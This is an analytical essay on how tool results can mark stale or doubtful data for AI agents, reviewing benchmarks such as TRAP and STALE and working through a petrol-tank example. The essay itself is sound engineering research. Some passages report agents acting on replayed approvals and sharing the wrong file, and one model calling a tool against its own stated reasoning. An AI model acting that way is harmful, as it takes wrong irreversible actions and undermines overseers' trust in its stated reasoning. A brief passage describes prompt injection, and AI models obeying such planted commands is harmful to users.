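The first prediction applies in part to models. A model cannot overlook a mark in the same way a person can, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it can recognise a mark and still not use it. Marks can nevertheless affect models. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), removing labels for outdated facts from a test lowered accuracy by up to 14 points, so the systems had been using them. In *TRAP* (2026), a test with replayed tool results, visible freshness fields stopped an agent from acting on a very old result in four out of ten trials.

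Stating the consequence saves a person or model from having to infer it, but some readers can infer it themselves. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones with a voice assistant. People who had heard in advance which drone to watch understood "battery low" almost as reliably as the full alert naming the drone, and acted sooner. The shorter alerts also left time for other warnings, an advantage that matters less in text. A capable model with all the relevant facts might likewise need only the data's age. A fair test would give the agent the filling rate in both conditions, because otherwise the condition that states the consequence would also provide more information.

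The least certain prediction is that an agent will disregard marks after some prove false. The evidence is mixed even for humans. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) describes such an effect in health care and systems monitoring, but reports that air traffic controllers did not show it. An operator can grow used to false marks over months, but an agent that starts each session without memory of the last could do so only within a session, through stored notes or in training.

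Some models also make the opposite error, checking when a check isn't worthwhile. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on deciding when to rely on an imperfect partner. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 cases where no test was worth its price, while GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios. However, these scenarios stated the costs and how the partner behaved, and an ordinary tool result doesn't include that information.

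The loss of marks in summaries follows most directly from the task itself, because a summary has to leave something out and the value usually looks more important than the doubt about it. The loss is not inevitable, however. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent unsupported claims through five agents in a row. As plain text, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning to the end when one model did all five steps. When each claim travelled in a structured record with its source and support status, 97% did. Agents copied the whole record correctly in 84% to 94% of handovers, depending on the stage. If errors were independent and nothing repaired them, about 60% of the records would still be correct after all five handovers. Marks are therefore most likely to be lost in free text and may survive in structured data.

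Greater trust in unmarked values also follows from the task, and it is justified up to a point. In the earlier example of 1,000 values with 10 errors, marking reduced the chance that an unmarked value was wrong from 1% to about 0.1%. But if all 10 errors came from stuck gauges that no check could detect, an unmarked value would still have about a 1% chance of being wrong, and the extra trust would be a mistake. Testing this prediction therefore requires a fault that the marking system cannot catch.

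Liu and Gao's results suggest that this mistake is likely. Their models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and seven other models showed the same difference. This may be partly because false alarms were easier to disprove, since the model could find the supposedly missing check in the code. An absent mark is also a weaker assurance than a written statement that all is well, so the effect could be smaller in tool results.

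## Do agents act on freshness marks in tool results?

Some agents act on freshness marks, depending on the model, the wording of the mark and whether the agent has better information available. The closest test so far is ReplayBench, a set of simulated tasks that *TRAP* introduced in October 2026. It reproduces a fault that can happen when software caches or queues tool results, in which the agent receives a genuine earlier result again after it is no longer valid.

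### An old approval comes back

In the file-sharing task, an agent must check that a report has approval before sharing it. The software gives the agent an unaltered approval from an earlier task, which names a different file. If the agent then shares the wrong file, a separate program that inspects the simulated system records an error.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, ten trials in each condition. In some conditions, the approval included three extra fields showing its age and version.

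| What the agent saw | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|
| Fresh or moderately old approval, fields hidden or shown | 10 of 10 in every condition |
| Very old approval, fields hidden | 10 of 10 |
| Very old approval, fields shown | 6 of 10 |
| File's state had changed, no mention of the permission | 10 of 10 |
| Notice that the earlier permission had been revoked | 2 of 10 |

With only ten trials per condition, chance would produce a difference as large as 10 against 6 about 9% of the time even if the fields had no effect (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). For the revocation notice, the figure is below 0.1%. The 10 of 10 may also overstate how badly GPT-5.5 does without the fields. In the main test, which had no such fields, it shared the wrong file in 7 of 10 trials, and in 26 of 30 when the researchers ran more. The 6 errors in 10 with the fields are barely better than that 7 in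 10, but the 2 in 10 with the revocation notice are still far below 26 in 30.

The age field contained the label "high_stale" instead of a number of minutes, so the experiment tested a plain stale mark. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could work out that a 40-minute-old approval was too old. The main reason to reject the approval was that it was for the wrong file, however recent it was. When the age field correctly marked a fresh approval as fresh, it gave the agent no warning that the file was wrong.

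The revocation notice led to fewer errors than the age fields (2 versus 6), but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The notice also gave the agent a new fact, while the age fields left it to guess whether anything had changed. In one trial with the notice, the agent recognised that the authorisation was "currently revoked" and stopped. In another, it received the same kind of notice but shared the file without ever mentioning it.

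### Different models, and checks outside the model

The main test covered eight models in seven kinds of task, and error rates varied widely between models. On average, 1.9% of trials ended in an error with Claude Opus 5, 21.9% with Qwen3.8-Max, 87.6% with GPT-5.5 and 96.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation, and the software framework around it explained less than 1%. GPT-5.5's response to freshness fields is therefore a poor guide to how other models would respond. Claude Opus 5 made so few errors that a freshness mark would have had almost none to prevent.

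However, spotting the wrong file name is easier than spotting an expired approval for the right file. When the researchers tested expired approvals, 22 of 24 combinations of model and framework failed in every trial. The failures included Qwen3.8-Max, which had never shared the wrong file in the main test. Nothing marked the approvals as expired, so the agents could have caught the fault only by checking the permission again.

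The researchers also tried three runtime checks:

- *Call matching*: the software delivers a result only to the request that produced it.
- *Single-use tickets*: each result can authorise one action, and only once.
- *State versions*: the software refuses an action based on an older version of the object.

Each check eliminated the errors in email and file-sharing tasks with GPT-5.5 and blocked no legitimate action. With tickets and state versions, the agent still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the software refused it.

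Each combination of task and fault had only ten trials. Since the checks follow fixed rules, the larger uncertainty is whether a rule covers every fault that will occur. A simpler check that compared only object names stopped the wrong-file errors but missed every case in which the agent repeated a completed action on the right object.

### An "unverified" tag

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested a plain mark on more models. An agent had to grant access requests, refuse them, or refer them to somebody else. It used a stored note that listed a user named Alice as an administrator, though she had only a viewer's rights. Kwon presented the note as a plain fact, with a tag describing it as unverified, or with an instruction not to trust it. A further test used a correct note to see what harm the tag would do.

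| Model | Wrongly granted, no tag | Wrongly granted, with tag | Needlessly referred, with tag on a correct note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

In this task, GPT-4o mini and Qwen ignored a passive tag, as Kwon concludes agents do, but the tag prevented most of Claude Sonnet's errors. The instruction not to trust the note prevented all errors in all five models, but it also made them refer every request when the note was correct.

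The tag appeared on both correct and incorrect notes, as "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment, so the agent couldn't use it to tell them apart. Referring every tagged case is therefore sensible if a wrong grant does enough harm. When Kwon let three of the models check the note against a staff directory, they made the right decision every time. The directory was always correct, though, so the test doesn't show what happens when both sources are old.

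Wording may also matter. In another of Kwon's tests, the sentence itself described Alice's role as "recorded but never verified", and all five models wrongly granted 1% of requests or fewer. The two tests used different sets of requests, so they don't isolate the effect of the wording, but the gap is large for GPT-4o mini and Qwen, which had not responded to the tag at all.

### Does the agent know when to look again?

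An agent that notices an old value still has to decide whether it is too old to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested this with 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to published regulations. In each conversation, a tool had already supplied the information needed for the user's last question. The researchers varied how much time passed before that question, and at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The final test used the 3,016 cases on which the judges largely agreed.

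The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, the same as guessing. A model that calls it 80% of the time when it should and 50% of the time when it shouldn't scores 65%.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, the best still scored below 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, both when people wanted a new call and when they didn't, so the models became more cautious without getting much better at recognising which data had aged. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, perhaps because they used the number of messages to estimate roughly how much time had passed.

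Stating the elapsed time directly, so that the models had nothing to subtract, hardly improved scores. This is weak evidence against the prediction that a stated age works better than a timestamp, because the format of a time can't matter much to a model that doesn't take time into account. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, it included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. The models mostly never began the subtraction that NASA's pilots found too much work.

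A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training worked best. After training on about two-thirds of the cases, several small open models did far better in settings that were not in their training data.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. They were also scored against human judges' preferences. A tool call the judges didn't want may have wasted a few seconds, but that often does less harm than acting on a value that has changed.

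### When dates are enough

Dates are much more effective when the agent has an old and a new fact side by side. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, used facts that had changed over the years, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's move from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. A memory search found up to five stored statements, and a model had to use them to say which team Sagan rode for now. With a search that kept the old statements but put the current one first, the results on 468 questions were:

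| Model | Correct without dates | Correct with the year shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 95.7% |

The year therefore almost eliminated the problem. But the question asked for the current team, and the model's input included the right answer, whereas an agent reading a stale tank level usually has no newer figure to use instead.

Software can also discard a good mark before the model sees it. Graphiti, one of the memory programs Murshed tested, marks a fact as invalid when a newer one replaces it, but its default search ignores the marks. When Murshed put the valid facts first, a model answering from the results improved from 59.3% to 89.3% on 150 facts. The Royal Majesty's autopilot similarly ignored marks showing that its position data was invalid.

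### When the date means something else

Dates help only if they are correct. In Murshed's test, a date-ranked search put a correct result first 92.5% of the time. Scrambling the dates reduced that to 48.4%, barely better than a search that ignored dates.

Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler error in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the correct time of its last revision, and asked about a date on which the newer version was right. Each version also had a collection date, the date when someone fetched the copy. The collection date doesn't show which text is newer, just as the time when a provider assembles a weather mosaic doesn't show when the radars scanned the storm.

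One version's collection date matched the date in the question, and the other's was the following day. Moving the matching date from the newer version to the older one, while changing nothing else, lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Telling the models not to select by collection time barely helped. Dates far from the one in the question had much less effect, so the models were not simply choosing the version with the earliest collection date. The effect was small in two stronger commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

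Unlike the agents that ignored an "unverified" tag, these open models gave too much weight to a mark that should not have affected the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in seven earlier models. When the researchers added invented publication dates to passages, the models moved some passages by as many as 95 places in a ranking.

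The age of a cache can mislead in the same way. According to *ChurnBench* (2026), it is a poor guide to how outdated a record is, which depends on how often the software refreshes the record and how quickly the thing it describes changes. A cache built last year can hold a price from a minute ago, and an agent that can see only the cache's build date would distrust that good value.

### Recognising an outdated memory without using that knowledge

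Work on agents' long-term memory clearly shows the difference between understanding that information is doubtful and acting on that doubt. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day might later mention a broken leg. The researchers then asked the agent three separate questions: whether the user still cycled to work, what commute it would suggest for the week, and how to maintain the bike "since the user rides a bike every day".

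The table gives results for the simpler scenarios, in which both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives.

| Model | Recognised that the old fact was outdated | Used the new fact in a plan | Rejected a question that assumed the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 29% | 2% |

In scenarios like the broken leg, where the model has to work out a knock-on effect, Gemini's results fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

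Qwen3.5-27B recognised that a fact was outdated about twice as often as it used the new one. The old facts had no mark showing that they had expired, so this is only indirect evidence about marks. The third question is closer to everyday agent work. A user who writes "the tank is at 7.2 metres, so book the next delivery" has made the old reading part of the request, and an agent that follows instructions well may be less likely to challenge it.

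Poor memory search explains only some of these failures. With LightMem, a memory program, the model received the new evidence for 67.8% of the planning questions but still failed 78.6% of those. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use tools. The retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agents acted on it in 30 of them.

Explicit marks may help. Chao and colleagues built a memory program that labels old facts as stale when new evidence arrives and stops the model from relying on them. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Even with the program, the model recognised about 90% of outdated facts but used the new ones in only 32% to 43% of its plans. The program also changed how the model searched its memory, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

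Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, also passed such labels on to memories that depended on the outdated one. Without this step, errors rose from 3 to 11 on 300 questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Changes after the decision

A value can also expire between the decision and the action. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the power company announces a cut that will affect the restaurant's district. The choice was right when the assistant made it, and no freshness mark could have warned of the cut.

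If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time t is

e^(−λt)

Suppose the plan for a petrol tank changes once a day on average, and an agent books a delivery for six hours later. Even if the agent checks the plan when it books, the probability that the plan will still hold when the delivery arrives is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. The agent needs updates after booking to be more certain than this.

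Merimi and colleagues tested this with fictional decisions. In half of them, a later notice should have changed the model's choice. Models that received no notice were right 50% of the time, as expected. When models received the decisive notice, they changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases.

That is weaker evidence than it looks that agents act on a plainly stated change, because some models reacted to almost any announcement. In the 64 cases where the related news should not have changed the decision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its choice every time, Qwen3-235B 41% of the time and Ministral 8B 19%. The two weaker models abandoned their choice in every case where the disruption would end before the activity began, because they had not checked when it would happen.

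Software can do part of that check. The researchers used a rule to discard notices about changes that would start only after the activity. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on 75 harder decisions rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, although a difference of this size could be chance.

### Marks lost when agents take notes

Memory programs turn conversations into short notes for later use, and the notes often leave out any doubt about the information. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact directly. In the other, the fact came only from a source such as a tool or a third party, which did not give the agent permission to act on it. Seven models then wrote notes using seven sets of instructions, most of them from existing memory programs.

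In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The other combination avoided this only because it kept none of the unauthorised claims. The averages are more informative, since a single note is enough to count a combination among the 48. On average, the notes kept 26.0% of the unauthorised claims and gave too much authority to 17.8%, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept had lost their mark.

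Asking the models to preserve who had made a claim and how certain it was reduced the loss of source status. About 67% of the surviving claims lost their source status when the researchers only required the models to keep the claim, compared with about 12% when they added this instruction.

In a full run from conversation to action, storing a label with each note cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels, so the labels did not make them noticeably more reluctant to act. These labels concern the source of a claim, so they are more like the mark for a substituted value than the mark for a stale one.

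Kwon tested what happens when a stored fact goes out of date. In four conversations, somebody mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and she later lost that role without anyone saying so. Two memory programs, mem0 and LangMem, stored the old role as a plain fact each time, and an agent then wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both programs updated the note and the agent granted none. The programs could not have detected a change nobody mentioned, but their notes also gave the agent no reason to check whether the role was current.

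Some software marks the summary as a whole. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), the coding tool Pi begins each shortened history with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. The agent can infer from this notice that details may be missing, but not which of the remaining statements were doubtful.

### Gaps in the evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether false marks make an agent disregard true ones. A test would need to show an agent several marks that prove false and then a true one, within one session or in its stored notes. In Merimi and colleagues' study, the weaker models reacted too readily to misleading notices, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. But those models made each decision separately and never learned that an earlier notice had been misleading.

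The prediction that agents trust an unmarked faulty value more when other values are marked also needs a direct test. ReplayBench either showed the freshness fields throughout a condition or hid them throughout, so the agent never saw marked and unmarked results together.

Industrial quality codes are another gap in the research, although language models already work with the systems that produce them. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a language-model system that connects to OPC UA servers and streams live readings into a model of a factory. A survey cited in *Beyond Thresholds* (2026) reports that language models applied naively to sensor data give invented or physically incoherent answers, and that structuring the data first improves the results. But nobody seems to have measured whether an agent understands that "good, local override" may mean a number someone typed in hours ago. The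 results with "unverified" and "high_stale" may overestimate how well agents would handle such codes, because those labels sound more like warnings.

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplying a mark is not enough for an agent to use it | Supported for several models, but not when a newer fact is beside the old one | Two of Kwon's five models made as many wrong grants with the tag as without it; dates almost eliminated errors in Murshed's test |
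| 2. A stated age works better than a timestamp | Contradicted, weakly | Stating the elapsed time hardly helped in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, where models made little use of time in either form |
| 3. A stated consequence works better than an age | Untested | The revocation notice in *TRAP* did better than the age fields, but it added a new fact and the difference could be chance |
| 4. Frequent false marks lead agents to disregard true ones | Untested | No experiment with repeated false marks |
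| 5. Marks disappear in summaries and handovers | Supported for free text | About two-thirds of the surviving claims lost their source status in Zhan and colleagues' test, but only about 12% when the instructions asked for it |
| 6. Where some values carry marks, agents trust unmarked faults more | Untested | No experiment that mixed marked values with unmarked faults |

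## How should a tool tell an agent that its data is doubtful?

A tool result should include the value, its observation time and the reason for any doubt. For dangerous uses, it should also state the consequence. Experiments with agents support parts of this advice, and the rest is inferred from failures of people and software. Wording alone is not enough for irreversible actions, since GPT-5.5 still shared the wrong file in two out of ten trials when given an explicit revocation notice.

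### One reading, written four ways

Suppose the agent planning the night's deliveries asks for the level in petrol tank T7 at 02:20. The tank overflows at 9.0 metres and is filling at 6 centimetres a minute. The last reading, 7.2 metres, dates from 01:40, just before the link to the gauge failed. The tool could return any of these results:

```
1. tank: T7; level: 7.2 m

2. tank: T7; level: 7.2 m; observed: 01:40

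3. tank: T7; level: 7.2 m; age: 40 min; quality: uncertain, last usable value

4. tank: T7; level: 7.2 m; age: 40 min; quality: uncertain, last usable value;
   reason: no contact with the gauge since 01:40;
   usable for: working out when the tank could have become full;
   not usable for: starting or continuing a delivery
```

| Version | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| 1. Bare value | Whether the reading is current, with nothing to prompt the question |
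| 2. Value and timestamp | The current time, the reading's age, whether that age is normal, and the level now |
| 3. Value, age and quality code | What the code means, the level now, and whether a delivery is safe |
| 4. Value, age, reason and permitted uses | The level now, how to stop the flow, and whom to tell |

At the known filling rate, the tank may have been full since 02:10. An agent could calculate this from any version except the first, but only the fourth prompts it to. No published experiment appears to have compared the four versions, so it is only an inference that the fourth would work best.

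The fourth version has a weakness that the others lack, because a restriction in a tool result can look like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads. Developers train agents to resist such commands. In *TRAP*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 acted on results replayed from another task, but made no errors when the researchers inserted an explicit instruction to act on the wrong object. Models that disregard planted commands might also disregard "do not start a delivery". It is probably safer to describe what the reading is good for, as the fourth version does, and to explain the fields in the tool's description, which reaches the agent with the developer's own instructions.

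### Which time, and in what form

The time in a tool result should be the observation time, with a clear name such as "measured at". Pilots who trusted the displayed age of a radar image could misplace a storm by miles even if they calculated correctly. Oh and colleagues misled five open models just by moving a collection date from one version of a page to another. If a tool also returns the time it fetched the reading, the agent may confuse the two timestamps. Developers who need the fetch time to trace faults can keep it in a log that the agent does not see.

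Some tools have no observation time to report because a cache between them and the gauge kept only the time it stored the reading. The result should then give the observation time as unknown. This will make some good readings look doubtful, but using the cache's time instead could make an old reading look new.

Calculating the elapsed time for the agent seems to help little. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, showing the elapsed time alongside the clock time made no difference to most models and improved the others by at most 4%.

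A stated age also goes out of date as the agent works. A timestamp stays correct, but the agent can use it only if the software supplies the current time with each new message or tool result. The software could instead recalculate every age before each step, but this would cost more because many model providers charge less for input unchanged since the previous call.

The tool can also state the consequence as a clock time, such as "Could be full from 02:10", which remains correct whenever the agent reads it. But the time depends on the filling rate, which may rise without the tool detecting it, as the flow did at Buncefield. If the tank could fill at up to 10 centimetres a minute, the warning should give 01:58. Nobody appears to have tested such warnings on agents.

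### How much to mark

A single word, such as "suspect", is short and easy for a program to check, but it hides the reason for the doubt. Separate fields for validity, source and time keep the reason, though they can appear to contradict each other. For example, a level that somebody typed in may be marked both "good" and "local override".

The tool can send the separate fields for programs to use, along with a plain phrase generated from them, such as "typed in by an operator at 22:15". Kwon's tests give some support for plain wording, since two models that ignored an "unverified" tag did respond when the sentence itself expressed the doubt.

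A full mark adds text, and models tend to become less accurate as their input grows. The fourth version of the tank reading has 234 characters, while the bare value has 22, so 1,000 readings would take 234,000 characters instead of 22,000. If only the 59 doubtful values in the earlier example of 1,000 readings had the long form and the rest were bare, the total would be about 34,500 characters.

If a tool marks only exceptions, an agent can't tell whether an unmarked value passed its checks or was never checked. A line at the top of the result can show which, such as "checked 1,000 of 1,000 values at 02:20; 59 exceptions". If the checking software stops, the line will be missing or its time will be old. FirstEnergy's operators had no such line when their alarms failed. That the line would help agents is an inference, and an agent could overlook it as easily as any other mark.

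### Keeping the mark attached

Each result should also identify the tank, because software sometimes delivers a correct result to the wrong place. *TRAP* cites a 2026 security flaw in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Because of the flaw, shared state could send one client's responses to another. If tank T7's reading ended up in a task about tank T9, an accurate age for the reading would not reveal the error.

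A tool should refer to the same thing by the same name each time. Murshed had GLM-4.6 update a store of facts as new ones arrived, and a model then answered 98.0% of 150 questions correctly. When new facts could arrive under a short form of a name, accuracy fell to 81.3%. The search often failed to find the older entry under the full name, so the outdated fact stayed in the store.

The results of an agent's calculations also need marks, assigned using one of the rules that control systems already use. The simplest approach is to have a tool do the calculation and carry the marks from the inputs to the result, so the agent does not have to remember them.

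Summaries are harder because the agent writes them in its own words. Three recent systems show ways to keep track of where a statement came from:

- *LMLineage* (2026) labels each sentence an agent writes with the type of source, the particular source and a confidence weight. The labels stay with the content when later turns reuse it. They point to positions in the original text instead of copying it, so they take up little storage.
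- *TRACER* (2026) requires each sentence to cite an exact string from a tool's output, and to label the relation between the two, for instance as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A program can check the string character by character.
- *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, distinguishes links that its software observed between files from links that the model merely declared. It never upgrades a declared link to an observed one.

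All three record where information came from but not its age or quality, which a developer would have to add. *TRACER*'s rule would also let an agent quote "7.2 m" exactly and omit the words "last usable value" next to it. For measurements, the rule should require the agent to cite the whole record.

The ban on upgrades in *K-Dense BYOK* would suit data-quality marks. Only a new measurement should change a value's mark from "last usable" to "current". If the agent writes in its notes that the level is confirmed, the mark should stay "last usable". Cao and Dou's results with structured records are encouraging, but they come from tests on written claims, and nobody appears to have run the same test with sensor readings.

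### Marking or withholding

A tool can also withhold a doubtful value and return a blank. This protects against an agent that ignores marks, but it can remove the best evidence available. Suppose the links to two tanks failed at 01:40, when one stood at 7.2 metres and the other at 3.0. Both are filling at 6 centimetres a minute. By 02:20 the first may be overflowing, while the second should be at 5.4 metres, with an hour to spare. An agent that has the last usable values can work out which tank is urgent, but one that gets two blanks has to stop both deliveries or risk a spill.

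Deleting old information carries a similar risk, because a weaker model can delete facts that the agent needs along with outdated ones. In Murshed's memory test, GLM-4.6 made 135 deletions and removed every version of only 1.3% of the facts. When a smaller model made the decisions, 17.3% of the facts were lost and only 80.7% of the answers were right.

Withholding makes more sense when the value has nothing to do with the question. When the call-matching check in *TRAP* withholds an approval for a different file, the agent loses nothing, because that approval isn't evidence about the right file. The same goes for another tank's level, or for a value the equipment marks as invalid. An old reading from the right tank should stay visible with its mark.

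When a tool withholds a value, the result should show that it was withheld and why, because a blank is as ambiguous to an agent as it is to an operator.

### When trading systems paused

Automated trading shows what can happen when many systems stop at the same time. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released their joint findings on 30 September, according to CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*.

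Many large firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved suddenly, rather than when the data carried a mark of poor quality. A sudden move can mean that the market is crashing or that the data is wrong, and the joint report lists erroneous data among the possibilities that firms considered during the pause.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, explained in May 2011 that the pauses had made the shortage of buyers and sellers worse. Some firms widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell, others offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely. More than 300 securities fell by over 60% from their prices at 2:40 p.m. More than 20,000 trades, many at a penny a share, were later cancelled.

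Each pause could still have been sensible for the firm, which might otherwise have lost a lot of money on false prices. The harm came from many firms pausing together. Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 1,000 shares, and sellers want to sell 6,000. If two pause, the other eight can buy everything on offer. If six pause, the remaining four can buy only 4,000, and the price has to fall until somebody wants the other 2,000.

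Pausing a whole market seems to have worked better. CME Group, which runs a futures exchange, stopped matching orders for its main share-index future for five seconds. According to its testimony, the future stopped falling at that moment, while the share market kept dropping steeply. The future then rallied for the rest of the session. CME Group partly credits the pause, but it has an interest in defending its safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it. One plausible reason the pause worked better is that the exchange stopped both buyers and sellers, while the firms' pauses removed buyers from a market where others were still selling.

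Agents that share a model, a data source and an age limit could also stop together. If one failed link made every agent at a fuel company refuse deliveries, the company's tanks would not overflow, but its customers might run out of fuel. Developers should plan what happens after a refusal. One option is to act on a smaller scale, as the firms that offered to trade less did. When an old reading shows a tank is nearly empty, an agent could reduce the flow and ask someone to check the level.

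### Who should decide what

These trade-offs suggest that the tool should report the condition of the data, the agent should decide about steps it can undo, and a runtime check should block irreversible actions based on invalid data. Parts of this proposal have some experimental support, but no published test appears to have combined them on old readings that may still be usable.

| Part | Job in the tank example | What tests support | Main cost |
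|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Report 7.2 metres, measured at 01:40, with the link lost since | Marks changed some models' decisions but not others' | More text, and the tool has to know the observation time |
| Agent | Pause the delivery, look for another reading or ask the depot | Three of Kwon's models chose correctly every time when they could check a directory, which was always right | Extra calls and some poor judgements |
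| Runtime check | Refuse to pump petrol without a valid and recent enough level | Three kinds of check eliminated errors in small tests in *TRAP* | False refusals, and a rule to write for each action |

The agent is best placed to judge whether doubtful data can be used for a reversible step, because it knows the purpose of the task. A reading that is too old for pumping petrol may be good enough for drafting next week's schedule. The agent's judgement is less reliable as a last defence, because error rates in *TRAP* varied widely between models.

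An agent can also act against its own reasoning. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* reports that in about 25% of cases, the small model Qwen3-1.7B concluded in its reasoning that it should answer directly but then called a tool. The figure was about 2% for the three largest Qwen3 models. A runtime check should therefore examine the agent's action rather than its explanation. It should also take the level and observation time directly from the tool's record, since the agent may have copied the number without its mark.

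For the petrol tank, the check could calculate the oldest acceptable reading as

(9.0 metres − last level − safety margin) ÷ fastest filling rate

With a margin of 0.3 metres and a fastest rate of 0.1 metres a minute, a reading of 7.2 metres can be used for 15 minutes and a reading of 3.0 metres for 57 minutes. If the reading is 40 minutes old, the check would therefore block pumping into the first tank but not the second. When it blocks pumping, the check should give the agent the reason and a next step, such as requesting a new reading or calling the depot.

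Reversibility is partly a matter of degree. The exchanges could cancel trades that had seemed final, though at a cost. The pauses that firms had meant as a precaution did real damage, so developers need to assess the harm from stopping as well as from acting. Stopping a petrol delivery is usually safe, unlike stopping the flow of coolant to a reactor.

### False refusals and different limits

The strongest practical objection to runtime checks is that they will block good actions. In the example of 1,000 readings, if a check blocked one action for each marked value, about 50 of the 59 refusals would be unnecessary. If only a tenth of those actions were irreversible, and the check blocked only those and left the rest to the agent, there would be about six refusals, five of them unnecessary. There would be fewer unnecessary refusals, but each refusal would be just as likely to be unnecessary.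 Blocking is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal.

The checks in *TRAP* produced no false refusals, but they might wrongly refuse actions based on old readings that are still good. *TRAP* tested legitimate actions in a second stage, with fresh results, and excluded trials in which that stage did not finish. A company that introduces such a check should record every refusal and find out which were wrong. It could also let an authorised person override the check with a written reason, although people may come to approve overrides routinely.

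Different uses also need different limits. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* treats three minutes as a short gap for hotel bookings but a medium one for stock prices, where a short gap is three seconds. Even people often can't say when information is too old. The paper drops 2,576 of its 5,592 initial cases (46%) because the human judges were too unsure or divided about whether the agent should check again.

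This is a good reason not to put a single age limit in the tool. The tool can report the observation time and the reason for doubt, and the runtime check for each action can apply its own limit. The same reasoning weakens the case for the fourth version of the tank reading, since the tool's designer cannot foresee every use. That version's list of unsuitable uses should cover only known dangers and be labelled as incomplete, because an agent might otherwise assume that all other uses are allowed.

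A stuck gauge would pass all of these checks. For irreversible actions, the runtime check could also require agreement with an independent source, as the NTSB recommended for ships' positions after the Royal Majesty accident. For tank T7, the pumping record could be that source, but someone has to decide how large a disagreement to tolerate.
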